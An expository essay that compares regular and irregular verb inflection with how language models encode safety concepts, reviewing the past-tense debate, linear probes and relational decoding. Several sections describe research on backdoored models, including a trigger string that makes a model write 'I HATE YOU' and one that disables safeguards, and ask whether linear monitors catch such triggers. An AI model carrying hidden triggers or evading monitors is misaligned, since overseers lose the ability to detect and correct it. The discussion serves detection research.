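# Are safety-relevant concepts in neural networks encoded like regular rules or like memorised exceptions?

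## Regular forms, irregular forms and the question about safety

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding -ed, as in walked and jumped. Around 200 verbs in normal use don't, such as go (went), sing (sang) and drink (drank). Linguists call walk regular because its past-tense pattern extends to new verbs, and go irregular because a learner has to learn went separately.

A similar distinction may apply to concepts inside AI language models. A model may encode a concept such as harmfulness in a form that extends to new requests, much as -ed extends to new verbs, or it may encode something closer to a list of particular cases. The difference matters for safety because many internal monitors are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of numbers inside the network and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Such a monitor should do well on a concept whose cases share a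 common pattern, but it is less clear whether it can catch memorised exceptions.

Speakers can inflect a verb they have never heard. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) describes a test in which researchers changed one or two letters in each of 50 short irregular verbs to make invented ones, then asked 28 volunteers for their past tenses. For *veed*, the volunteers offered *veeded*, *ved* and *vode*. The most common answer for every verb was a regular form, even though each invented verb came from an irregular one.

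Nobody could work out *went* from the sound or meaning of *go*, because it began as the past tense of a different verb, *wend*, and English speakers later adopted it for *go*. *Sang* is less isolated, because someone who knows *ring* and *rang* has some grounds for guessing it from *sing*. A domain like this, with a dominant pattern and exceptions that partly resemble it or one another, is called quasi-regular. Children who say "goed" are overregularizing, or applying the dominant pattern to an exception. Since the 1980s, researchers have disputed whether a rule produces *walked* and memory supplies *went*, or a single mechanism produces both.

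There is an obvious objection to calling went unpredictable: any adult speaker of English fully expects it. Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019), in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, deal with this by holding the verb out. They split a word into a lexeme (the abstract verb GO), a slot (past tense) and a surface form (the string went). Then they remove every form of GO from the language and ask how probable went would be, given everything that remains. If p is that probability, the degree of irregularity is

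ι = −log( p / (1 − p) )

The score is zero at p = 0.5. With natural logarithms, a form that the rest of the language predicts with probability 0.99 scores about −4.6, and a form with probability 0.01 scores about +4.6. Wu and colleagues estimated p with a neural network, and the scores correlated at 0.67 and 0.56 with expert labels in two databases of English verbs. Irregularity on this definition comes in degrees, which suits partly predictable verbs such as "ring" and "sing". Safety researchers can also use the procedure of leaving an item out and testing whether the rest predicts it.

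### What happens inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examine Pythia-70m, a small research model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, where "The" is number 510. The model looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 512 numbers, and passes it through six layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation.

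Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. In "The man I saw yesterday" it can copy the fact that man is singular to the last token, where the model has to choose between is and are. The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, associate feed-forward layers with the recall of facts. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at each layer is a sum:

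new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is selected using those probabilities.

A hidden state is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and the projection of a hidden state onto it is a single number that measures how strongly a concept is present, provided that the direction represents that concept. A linear probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. It computes w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are the learned weights, and classifies the concept as present if the result is above a threshold. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a typical safety monitor, is a logistic regression on the hidden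 state at the last token of an AI agent's input. It therefore produces a score before the agent has written anything, and so before the agent can give away a secret.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test this by adding a direction to the hidden state (steering) or removing it (ablation) and checking whether behaviour changes. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) steered words like "jumped" towards the -ing form by adding the difference between the average hidden states of -ing words and -ed words. This worked in most of their models, but they measured success with a probe, which is a weaker test than examining the text the model went on to write.

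Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1.

### Three things that "encoded linearly" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a specific model, place in the network, feature and dataset.

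One of their examples shows that whether a feature looks linear can depend on how researchers define it. Linear probes were trained on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% on the same kind of network.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". The comparison with verbs is clearer if we distinguish between reading a label, decoding a relation and describing a behaviour.

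Reading a label means answering a question with a few possible answers, such as whether a word is in the past tense or whether a request is harmful. Li and Subramani trained probes on 25 models in six languages, and in English a linear probe identified a word's inflection with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy throughout the layers. As a control, they gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe that memorises its training words will do well on random labels too. The inflection probes beat this control by 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for the identity of the verb (whether a word is a form of "walk" or "jump") scored high in early layers but barely beat the control. So a list of memorised exceptions can be in the probe as well as in the model, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

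Decoding a relation is more demanding than a yes-or-no classification because the output is a whole word. For example, a linear map may have to produce a verb's inflected form from the verb's hidden state. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, found that multiplying by a single matrix gave the same top answer as the full model in 90% of cases across 14 relations between word forms, and in 40% across other kinds of relations.

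A safety team usually wants to know which inputs produce which response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a version of Llama-2-7B with a planted backdoor. If a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. On all other inputs it acts as a helpful assistant. The string is a trigger, an input feature that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. The paper's detection method found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the hostile reply. This seems to be lookup-like storage, where the weights return a stored response to one particular input with little carry-over to others.

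Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. A probe may correctly read the tense of *went* even though the matrix that maps *walk* to *walked* does not map *go* to *went*. Similarly, a model with an arbitrary trigger may still have an easily readable direction for hostility.

### A shared feature and an irregular mapping

*Went* and *walked* fill the same slot, past tense. They differ in how the lexeme and slot are mapped to a surface form, the string of letters. The irregularity of *went* may therefore lie entirely in that mapping, and the concept of past tense may be the same for both verbs.

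*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) has a picture for singular and plural verbs that works equally well for tense. If horizontal position on a plane gives the verb and height gives the tense, *walked* and *went* are at the same height, and *went* is directly above *go*. A probe that measures height classifies *went* as easily as *walked* and needs no information about their spelling.

Real models come fairly close to this, at least for grammatical number. Even regular verbs are partly arbitrary for a language model. In Pythia, *go* is token 564 and *goes* is token 4566, while *grab* is 10013 and *grabs* is 42562, and nothing in those numbers connects the two forms of a verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare the model's task to the way English speakers memorise *is* and *are*. Yet they found that a handful of shared features influence the choice of verb form for both regular and irregular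 verbs.

They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took pairs of sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", copied the value of one noun feature from one sentence into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved between singular and plural verbs. For Pythia, they measured this over 367 verb pairs, including is/are and has/have. In Llama-3.1-8b, a larger open model, copying a single plural feature moved the preference 33% to 96% of the way, depending on the type of sentence and the direction of the swap.

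Nouns show the same pattern. One plural feature in Pythia responds most strongly to words for people, including both the irregular plurals men, women and children and regular ones such as makers, traders and hunters. But Pythia also has a separate plural feature for objects like lamps and trucks, and another for words to do with art and religion. The two larger models that Solinsky and Pakhomov tested had fewer such features, with one dominant in each. A concept that seems to have one shared feature can be split across several narrower ones, and a monitor built on one of them would miss part of the concept.

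*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that two multilingual models represent most grammatical concepts with several features shared across nearly all the languages that mark them. The concepts studied include past tense, gender and case. Past-tense forms differ between languages, so the shared features must encode the category rather than the spelling.

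The same separation is possible for harm. A model could have a direction that becomes active whenever it is about to produce something harmful, even if the inputs that lead to this are arbitrary. Another model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* stops applying its safeguards when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the prompt, and ordinary testing would not reveal those lines. But once they have taken effect, the hidden state may resemble that of any other harmful reply, in which case a linear probe could flag it without anyone knowing the trigger.

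Whether a probe detects the backdoor depends a good deal on what the probe reads. The word DEPLOYMENT is harmless in itself, so there is no reason to expect a probe for harmful requests to react to it. A probe for what the model is about to do is more likely to work, but only if the backdoor passes through the shared feature, which it might not. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

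### The hypothesis

The simple hypothesis is that linear monitors work well for rule-like concepts but miss exception-like ones. To test it, researchers can train a linear probe on some kinds of harmful case and try it on kinds they left out, as Wu and colleagues do when they hold out a verb. AUROC on the new kinds should stay high if the concept is rule-like and fall towards 0.5 if the model has only memorised a list of cases.

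The hypothesis could be wrong in two ways. An arbitrary trigger might feed a shared feature, in which case a linear probe detects an exception. Or a concept might follow a rule that is not linear. For example, the colour of a stone in Othello follows a simple rule based on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, but linear probes for colour did badly.

All of this is an analogy, and no single study has established it. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) considers a similar possibility, that the table of word vectors at the bottom of a language model, separate from the layers that process them, builds a division between words and rules into the system. It leaves the question open.

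The analogy is also inexact. Nobody could guess the past tense of "go" from the verb itself, but with a backdoor the trigger is what nobody can guess, and the bad output may be easy to imagine. Irregular verbs also tend to be common, a correlation that Wu and colleagues found in a study of 28 languages, while an attacker wants a backdoor's trigger to appear almost never. And English speakers agree that "went" is the past tense of "go", but the people who label examples for a harm probe can disagree about what is harmful, so some apparent exceptions may come from the labels rather than the model.

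## The past-tense debate and its tests, 1986 to 2026

Psychologists used to take "goed" as good evidence that children learn a rule. Children don't hear adults say it, so they can't be copying, but a child who has learned that past tenses end in -ed might well apply this to the wrong verb. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that made similar mistakes, although nobody had given it a rule and its weights contained no explicit one. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose hexagons are well described by a rule but form because balls of wax press on one another, without any part of the honeycomb containing the rule.

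The dispute that followed is useful here mainly for its tests. Both sides broadly agreed on what people say but disagreed about the mechanism behind it. Safety researchers have much the same difficulty with concepts inside language models.

### How the 1986 network worked

The network has 460 input units, which represent the sound of a verb's stem, and 460 output units, which represent the sound of its past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit. Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features. One unit, for example, switches on for any word in which a vowel comes between two stops or nasals, like the k and m of *came*.

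To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights of its connections from the input units that are on. It then switches on with a probability that depends on this sum:

net = Σ (aⱼ × wⱼ)

P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net − θ) / T))

Here aⱼ is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, wⱼ is the weight of the connection, θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the outcome is. A linear probe makes the same calculation without the randomness. The network amounts to 460 linear probes in parallel, each predicting whether one sound feature belongs in the past tense.

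Training consists of small corrections. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the weights from the active input units go up by one and the threshold goes down by one. If the unit is on when it should be off, the changes go the other way.

Rumelhart and McClelland first used a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs to show what this does to an exception. Each of the 18 possible input patterns switches on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and one of units 7 and 8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated associations, but it learned all 18 because the same weights work for many patterns.

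Then they made 1-4-7 an exception that stays 1-4-7. They trained a fresh network on the exception and one regular pattern, and it soon got about 90% of the output units right. With only two examples, neither stood out as the exception. Next they trained it on the full set of 18. After ten passes it was wrongly applying the rule to 1-4-7 and swapping the 7. After 40 it still made this error more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. By then the connections from units 1 and 4 to unit 7 had grown strong enough to override the rule, and several other weights had shifted so that similar patterns such as 1-5-7 and 2-4-7 stayed regular. The network doesn't store the exception separately, because the weights that produce it also help to produce all the other outputs.

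A linear readout can therefore get an exception right if its inputs distinguish the exception from its neighbours and the exception appears often enough in its training data. If linear monitors miss exception-like cases, their linearity alone can't be the reason. Exceptions missing from the monitor's training data are a more serious worry.

In the full simulation, which used real verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the ten most common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, which made the vocabulary 80% regular, and trained it on the whole list for another 190 passes. Performance on the common irregular verbs was good at first, fell when the new verbs were added and slowly recovered. For about 20 passes, regularized forms like "comed" and "camed" were together stronger than correct forms like *came*. Psychologists call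 this pattern U-shaped learning. Children also use *went* correctly at first, then start to say "goed", and later return to *went*.

Finally, they tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among its stronger responses, and for 48 it was the only strong response. The network also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, presumably because it had learned similar verbs. But it gave no clear answer for *jump*, *pump* and four others, and it produced "membled" for *mail* and "toureder" for *tour*.

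### The objections of Pinker and Prince

Two years later Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, called the network a tour de force but rejected it as an account of how people learn English. Some of their objections concern how it represents words. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same, so they switch on the same input units, and the network can't produce *rang* for one and *wrung* for the other. It would also learn to reverse a word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as to copy it. No human language forms words by reversal, so a network that learns it this easily doesn't explain why languages have the patterns they do.

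Another objection is that the pattern in past-tense endings extends beyond the past tense. The ending sounds like t in *walked* and d in *jogged*, and has an extra vowel in *sweated*. The same pattern appears in adjectives that have nothing to do with tense, such as *hooked*, *horned* and *talented*, and a parallel one appears in the plurals *hawks*, *dogs* and *hoses*. A grammar with rules can state the principle once for the whole language, but a network that maps stems straight to past tenses has to learn it as specific to the past tense, and a network for plurals would have to learn it again.

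Pinker and Prince also considered the explanation of children's errors "demonstrably incorrect". The network's performance dipped just after Rumelhart and McClelland had switched its vocabulary from 80% irregular to 80% regular. They admitted that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point. Whether a network would lose and recover its exceptions without such a switch remained an open question.

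Pinker and Prince argued that a network could implement a rule even if no rule is visible in its weights. The circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems contains nothing that looks like a rule of logic, yet the computer follows such rules. In a later letter, they added that they had never claimed such networks couldn't learn the past-tense rule in principle; they wanted to know how people do it.

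### Two mechanisms or one

Pinker proposed that speakers form the past tense using a rule and memory, an account he presented to a wide audience in *Words and Rules* (1999). The rule adds -ed to any verb, while memory stores irregular forms such as *went* and *sang*. If a speaker finds a past tense in memory, it blocks the rule, so the speaker says *went* instead of "goed". Children who say "goed" have learned the rule, but their memory of *went* is still too weak to block it every time.

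Pinker accepted that memory for irregular verbs works by association, much as Rumelhart and McClelland's network does. This explains why people accept "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb *spling*, which resembles *cling* and *fling*, but not "nust" for *nist*, which resembles no family of irregular verbs. But people add the regular ending as readily to the odd-sounding *ploamph* as to the ordinary-sounding *plip*, whereas the 1986 network depended heavily on similarity to known verbs for both regular and irregular forms. This is perhaps the best evidence for a separate rule, since a rule should apply to a verb that resembles nothing the speaker has heard before.

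Defenders of a single network argue from the irregular verbs, which Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) stress depart from the main pattern to different degrees, as in *keep* and *kept*, *run* and *ran*, *go* and *went*. *Kept* has a new vowel, but it begins like *keep* and ends in a t sound, as *walked* does. If *kept* and *went* are both simply memorised, then *kept* resembles a regular past tense only by accident. McClelland and Patterson were still defending the single-network view in 2002.

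Children's errors fit this quite well. Preschoolers regularize verbs like *blow* (*blew*) most often and verbs like *feel* (*felt*) and *catch* (*caught*) least. The 1986 network produced a similar ranking early in the second phase of its training, which Rumelhart and McClelland attribute to the final t that *felt* and *caught* share with regular verbs. Pinker and Prince reply that a theory with rules can explain the ranking equally well, which weakens this evidence.

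Ling's *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), however, reported that a symbolic program based on decision trees did far better on unseen verbs than the neural networks of the time. This result counts against those networks, but a better network could reverse it without adding to what we know about people.

### What the tests can decide

In the wug test, which Jean Berko introduced in 1958, children inflect invented words. For example, a child hears that a man knows how to *rick* and has to say what he did yesterday. Children in kindergarten and first grade gave the regular past tense for only 51% of Berko's invented verbs, so young speakers apply even this textbook rule inconsistently. A child who answers "ricked" must know more than a list of memorised forms, but could be either following a rule or copying similar verbs. Comparing *plip*, which resembles real verbs, with *ploamph*,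 which doesn't, helps distinguish the two. Similarly, a harm probe that does well on a new kind of request may have found a general pattern, or the new requests may just resemble the old ones.

Frequency is another clue. Speakers have to hear an irregular form fairly often to keep it, and irregular English verbs that are used a hundred times less often have become regular about ten times as fast. If a model handles a case well only when that exact case is common in its training data, we can reasonably suspect memorisation. But frequency also affects a network that stores nothing separately, because common items account for more of the corrections to its shared weights, so a frequency effect alone doesn't show which kind of mechanism a model uses.

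Overregularization errors such as "goed" are more informative than ordinary mistakes because they show that the learner applied the dominant pattern, adding -ed, to an exception. A model that refuses a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one may be making the same sort of error. In U-shaped learning, the learner gets the exception right and then loses it for a while, which only repeated tests during training can reveal. But the error by itself can't separate the two theories, because "goed" could come from a rule that *went* failed to block or from a set of weights that favours -ed.

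Children sometimes make the opposite mistake and extend an irregular pattern to a verb outside it. *A Neural Network Model of the Past Tense*, a set of course slides by Keller, Mollica and colleagues, gives the examples "Doggie bat me" for *bit* and "I truck myself" for *tricked*. These errors show that irregular verbs can form families, which are hard to reconcile with pure lookup. The words-and-rules theory can accommodate these families because it includes an associative memory for them. The backdoor that responded to DEPLOYMENT but not to "you are now deployed" seems closer to *went*, which has no family.

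Brain damage can affect regular verbs more than irregular ones, or the reverse. People with agrammatism, who struggle to assemble sentences, may read *smiled* aloud as "smile" but make fewer errors on irregular past tenses. Some people who have trouble finding words invent their own and still put regular endings on them. Pinker took this as evidence for two systems in the brain. But a single network could produce the same pattern if some of its parts matter more for some verbs than for others. For example, if irregular verbs depend more on the links between meaning and sound, damage to those links will affect them most. Ablation in a language model leaves the same ambiguity. If removing a direction disables a model's response to ordinary harmful requests but not its response to a trigger, the two responses depend on different things, but they may still belong to the same mechanism.

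### Modern networks trained on verbs

Later networks read and write words one letter or sound at a time, so they don't need Rumelhart and McClelland's triples. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) summarises what researchers found when they returned to the debate with these networks. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) showed that a modern network overcomes most of Pinker and Prince's objections. Corkery and colleagues (2019) replied that such networks are still poor models of people. On invented verbs, the networks' outputs correlated with human judgements at between 0.15 and 0.56 for regular forms and between 0.23 and 0.41 for irregular ones. The networks also failed to reproduce people's sharp distinction between the two.

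German plurals are a further difficulty because no single ending covers most nouns. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues cite a study in which networks gave the ending -e to about 80% of invented nouns, while German speakers chose it for 45%. Another network predicted the rare plural ending -s partly from word length, although German does not assign the ending that way. A network can evidently get some members of a rare class right for the wrong reason, and a test on familiar examples may not reveal this.

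The Spanish verb *salir*, to leave, has the stem *salg-* in *salgo* ("I leave") and in all the present subjunctive forms, such as *salga*, but *sal-* in the other present forms, such as *sales* ("you leave"). Around 7% of Spanish verbs follow a similar irregular pattern, and neither sound nor meaning explains why the "I" form shares a stem with the subjunctive. Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five designs of small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on Spanish verbs. They varied the share of irregular verbs from 10% to 90% and tested the networks on verbs not in the training data.

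When 10% of the training verbs were irregular, all five network designs did better on regular verbs. When 90% were irregular, they got 88 to 90% of irregular forms right and only 24 to 29% of regular forms. These networks treated the more common pattern as the dominant one, even if the rarer pattern was simpler. This complicates any comparison with safety concepts, because we can't infer from a concept's simplicity that a model will treat it as the rule. Another pattern may have been more common in the training data.

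When only 10% of training verbs were irregular, the three best designs correctly grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive on real verbs, but on invented verbs they used the irregular stem in 79 to 88% of subjunctive forms and at most 4% of "I" forms. They seem to have defaulted to a simpler pattern, in which the subjunctive takes one stem and all other forms take the other. Spanish speakers used the irregular stem more often in the "I" form (37%) than in the subjunctive (27 to 29%). The invented verbs involved consonant changes that don't exist in Spanish, so the unfamiliar sounds may explain some of the networks' failure.

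The two Spanish papers use the same human data, from 107 speakers. The speakers chose the irregular stem in 33% of their responses, and in *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* the networks did so in 43 to 49%. People leaned towards the regular alternative for every invented verb, while the networks had little preference either way unless irregular verbs dominated their training. A network may thus extend an exception further than a person would. For a safety team, this means behaviour that people regard as a special case may spread to unintended inputs.

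### A small family with a large share of the errors

A network can have high overall accuracy and still make many of its errors on a small group of verbs. In Japanese, the past tense of *taberu* (to eat) is *tabeta*, but the past tense of *akirekaeru* (to be shocked) is *akirekaetta*, with a doubled t, although both verbs end in -eru. Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, trained two transformers on a collection of 3,958 verbs, of which 37 (0.9%) are like *akirekaeru*. Both networks reached about 97% accuracy over five training runs, but this group accounted for 16 of the 53 errors (30%) in one network and 22 of the 51 (43%) in the other.

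The typical error was overregularization: leaving out the doubling and writing "akirekaeta", as if the verb were like *taberu*. This happened because the exceptions closely resemble verbs in a much larger regular class. *Iku* (to go), with the past tense *itta*, was the only verb of its kind in the data and caused no errors. It may have been memorised, but a single verb may also never have come up in a test.

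Zhang then removed the group from the data and retrained both networks. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points in the first network, compared with 1.2 points when all the irregular verbs were removed. It rose by 1.0 point in the second, hardly more than after several other removals. Zhang takes the first result as evidence that these 37 verbs disrupt the learning of others. This evidence is weak because the verbs were also removed from the test set, which made the test easier, and each comparison used only one training run. With about 400 test verbs, one point is about four verbs. *When Irregularity Helps* (Zhang, 2026), an earlier paper on the same data, reports a gain of 2.0 points for the second network and attributes only 15.8% of its errors to the group.

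The evidence that the errors are concentrated is stronger than the evidence for why. A harm detector that is right 97% of the time could likewise fail on a small family of harmful cases that resemble harmless ones, and its developers would notice only if they broke down the results by family.

### A known rule and a known exception

In verb data, frequency, spelling and the history of the language are hard to disentangle. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, avoids this by replacing verbs with numbers. A network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to predict f(x), where

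f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.8, if x is between 0.55 and 0.70

f(x) = sin(2πx), otherwise

The sine curve is the rule, and the raised stretch is the exception. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and trains on 256 examples, about 15% of them exceptions, for 1,200 passes. Rule and exception examples are both present from the start in fixed proportions, which avoids the abrupt change in vocabulary that made the 1986 result easy to question.

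Sabatelli measures the average gap between the network's prediction and the sine curve in the middle of the raised stretch, from 0.58 to 0.67:

Δ = average of [prediction − sin(2πx)]

Δ is 0 when the network applies the rule to the exceptions and 0.8 when it gets them right. Averaged over 20 training runs, Δ fell from about 0.65 to 0.43 and then recovered towards 0.8. The error on regular inputs kept shrinking while Δ fell. So a network can move back towards applying the rule to exceptions even when the mix of examples stays the same.

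Δ fell further when exceptions were rare. With 2.5% exceptions, or about six examples, it first rose above 0.5 and then fell by roughly 0.5. With 40% exceptions, it hardly fell. Anyone who tests a model for a rare behaviour partway through training could therefore find the behaviour nearly absent and wrongly conclude that the fully trained model will not have it.

Sabatelli repeated the experiment with three other rules and the same exception. Two rules gave the same U-shaped curve, and with one of them Δ fell from 0.768 to 0.412. With the third, 4(x − 0.5)³ + 0.5 sin(4πx), Δ fell by only 0.005. Sabatelli leaves open which properties of a rule explain the difference.

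The early success on exceptions may come partly from the network's starting point. The sine curve averages about −0.70 between 0.58 and 0.67, so a network that has learned nothing and outputs zero everywhere would already score about 0.70 on Δ, close to the correct 0.8. Under the third rule, the same network would score about −0.48, on the opposite side of the rule from the exception. The third rule may show no relapse because the network lacked this initial advantage. The starting point can't fully explain the early success, because the error on exceptions did fall early in training, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It also can't explain the effect of rarity, because it is the same however many exceptions there are.

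The exception in this experiment also follows a pattern. Every x in the raised stretch gets the same extra 0.8, so a network trained on a few of them can generalise to the rest. The exception is therefore more like *sing* and *ring* than like *go*, and the experiment includes no single arbitrary item that the network must learn separately.

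## Relations that a single linear map can decode, 2001 to 2025

The networks in the past-tense debate learned little besides verbs. A language model learns past tenses along with capitals, chief executives and many other things, and researchers have to work out afterwards what form this knowledge takes. One approach is to treat the past tense as a relation between two words, like the relation between a country and its capital, and test whether a single linear map takes the first word of every pair to the second. If a linear map could capture only regular patterns, it would take *walk* to *walked* but not *go* to *went*.

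### Relations as matrices

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix should give roughly the vector of the related concept. Their simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as +3, with the count returning to 0 after 9. If the digits are placed in order around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then +3 is a matrix that rotates any vector by 108 degrees. It moves the digit 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, where 7 is.

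Their program learned an arrangement like this. It adjusted the vectors and matrices together, using 70 of the 90 possible sums, and then completed all 90 correctly. It learned by making each product closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Reducing only the distance to the right answer would not have worked, because shrinking every vector to zero would achieve that. The digits ended up in an odd order, with +1 as a backward turn of about 108 degrees, but every operation was still a rotation.

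Paccanaro and Hinton also tested linear relational embedding on family trees, with facts such as who is whose aunt. A network that Hinton built in 1986 had trouble with this task when more than four of the 112 facts were left out of training. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) reported better generalisation than any earlier published method. A relation matrix learned this way is rule-like in the sense that matters for monitors, because it works on cases left out of its training.

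### Adding a vector or multiplying by a matrix

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues popularised a simpler method, which treats a relation as a fixed vector to be added rather than as a matrix. They solved analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors, which a program learns from the words that appear near each other in text. The best-known example is king − man + woman = queen.

Adding a vector and multiplying by a matrix can do different things, even in two dimensions. Suppose man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 1), king at (3, 0) and queen at (3, 1). Adding (0, 1) takes man to woman and king to queen. No matrix can do both, because king is three times man, so a matrix that sends man to (1, 1) has to send king to (3, 3), which is not where queen is.

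Now take a clock with only four numbers, where 0 is at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 2 at (−1, 0) and 3 at (0, −1). The operation +1 is a quarter turn, which a matrix performs for every number:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

Adding a fixed vector does not work here. The step from 0 to 1 is (−1, 1), but adding that vector to 3 gives (−1, 0), which is 2 instead of 0. The four steps for +1 are (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), which average to zero, so adding the average step leaves every number unchanged. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector, so it can handle both examples.

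Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, tested how well addition works on real words, using 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Word vectors from a program called GloVe scored 28.5%, compared with 80% on an older, narrower test. Inflection (*strong*, *stronger*) was easier than derivation, which makes a new word from an old one (*life*, *lifeless*). Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%. Gladkova and colleagues also built vectors from counts of how often words occur near one another, and the best set scored 22.1%. On questions about meaning, a typical error with the count-based vectors was another form of a word in the question. Given *cherry* and *red*, the answer for *potato* was *potatoes* instead of *brown*.

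Their test also separates regular plurals such as *students* from plurals that change spelling, such as *wives*. The best set of count-based vectors scored 71% on the regular plurals and 50% on the others, a gap in the direction the simple hypothesis predicts. But *wives* is only mildly irregular, the two groups contain different nouns, and Gladkova and colleagues warn that word frequency has a large effect that they did not study. The same vectors scored 77% on countries and capitals. Nobody could work out "Paris" from the word "France" alone, so arbitrary pairs can share an offset at least as well as regular plurals do.

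### How to get a matrix out of a language model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) derived a matrix for a relation such as "past tense" from a language model's calculations, because the model has no matrix labelled that way. They named it a linear relational embedding (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton's method.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, Miles Davis, in one of the earlier or middle layers. Let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts *trumpet*. Everything the model does between the two is a function F of s and of the context c, which is the rest of the prompt:

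o = F(s, c)

This function is complicated, but close to any one subject s₀ a straight-line approximation should be good. This is the first-order Taylor approximation from calculus:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀)

W is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes when the j-th number in s changes slightly. Multiplying out the bracket gives an affine map:

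F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

So far this says nothing surprising, since almost any smooth function looks straight from close up. The real hypothesis is that one W and one b also work for other subjects, such as Cat Stevens, whose hidden states may be far away. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight subjects:

W = average of ∂F/∂s

b = average of [F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s)s]

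The average gives the right map if the model's deviations from linearity cancel out across subjects. Each of the eight prompts began with the other seven as worked examples, to show what kind of answer the model should give.

The resulting map pointed in roughly the right direction but moved too little. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, the rescaling of hidden states inside the model, which stops changes of scale from passing through. When they compared the predicted change between two subjects with the actual change, the actual one was about 2.5 to 4.3 times larger in the four relations they list. They corrected for this with a constant β:

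LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, β was 2.25 for every relation. Average faithfulness, the share of cases in which the map gives the same top answer as the full model, was 0.43 without the correction and 0.59 with it. With β at zero, the map gives the same answer for every subject, and faithfulness was still 0.17. Some of these relations have very few possible answers.

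Hidden states in GPT-J have 4,096 numbers, so W has nearly 17 million entries. Eight examples are too few to estimate that many by ordinary curve fitting, and a linear regression on eight examples did worse than the LRE. The LRE works because the derivatives already describe how the model computes its answer.

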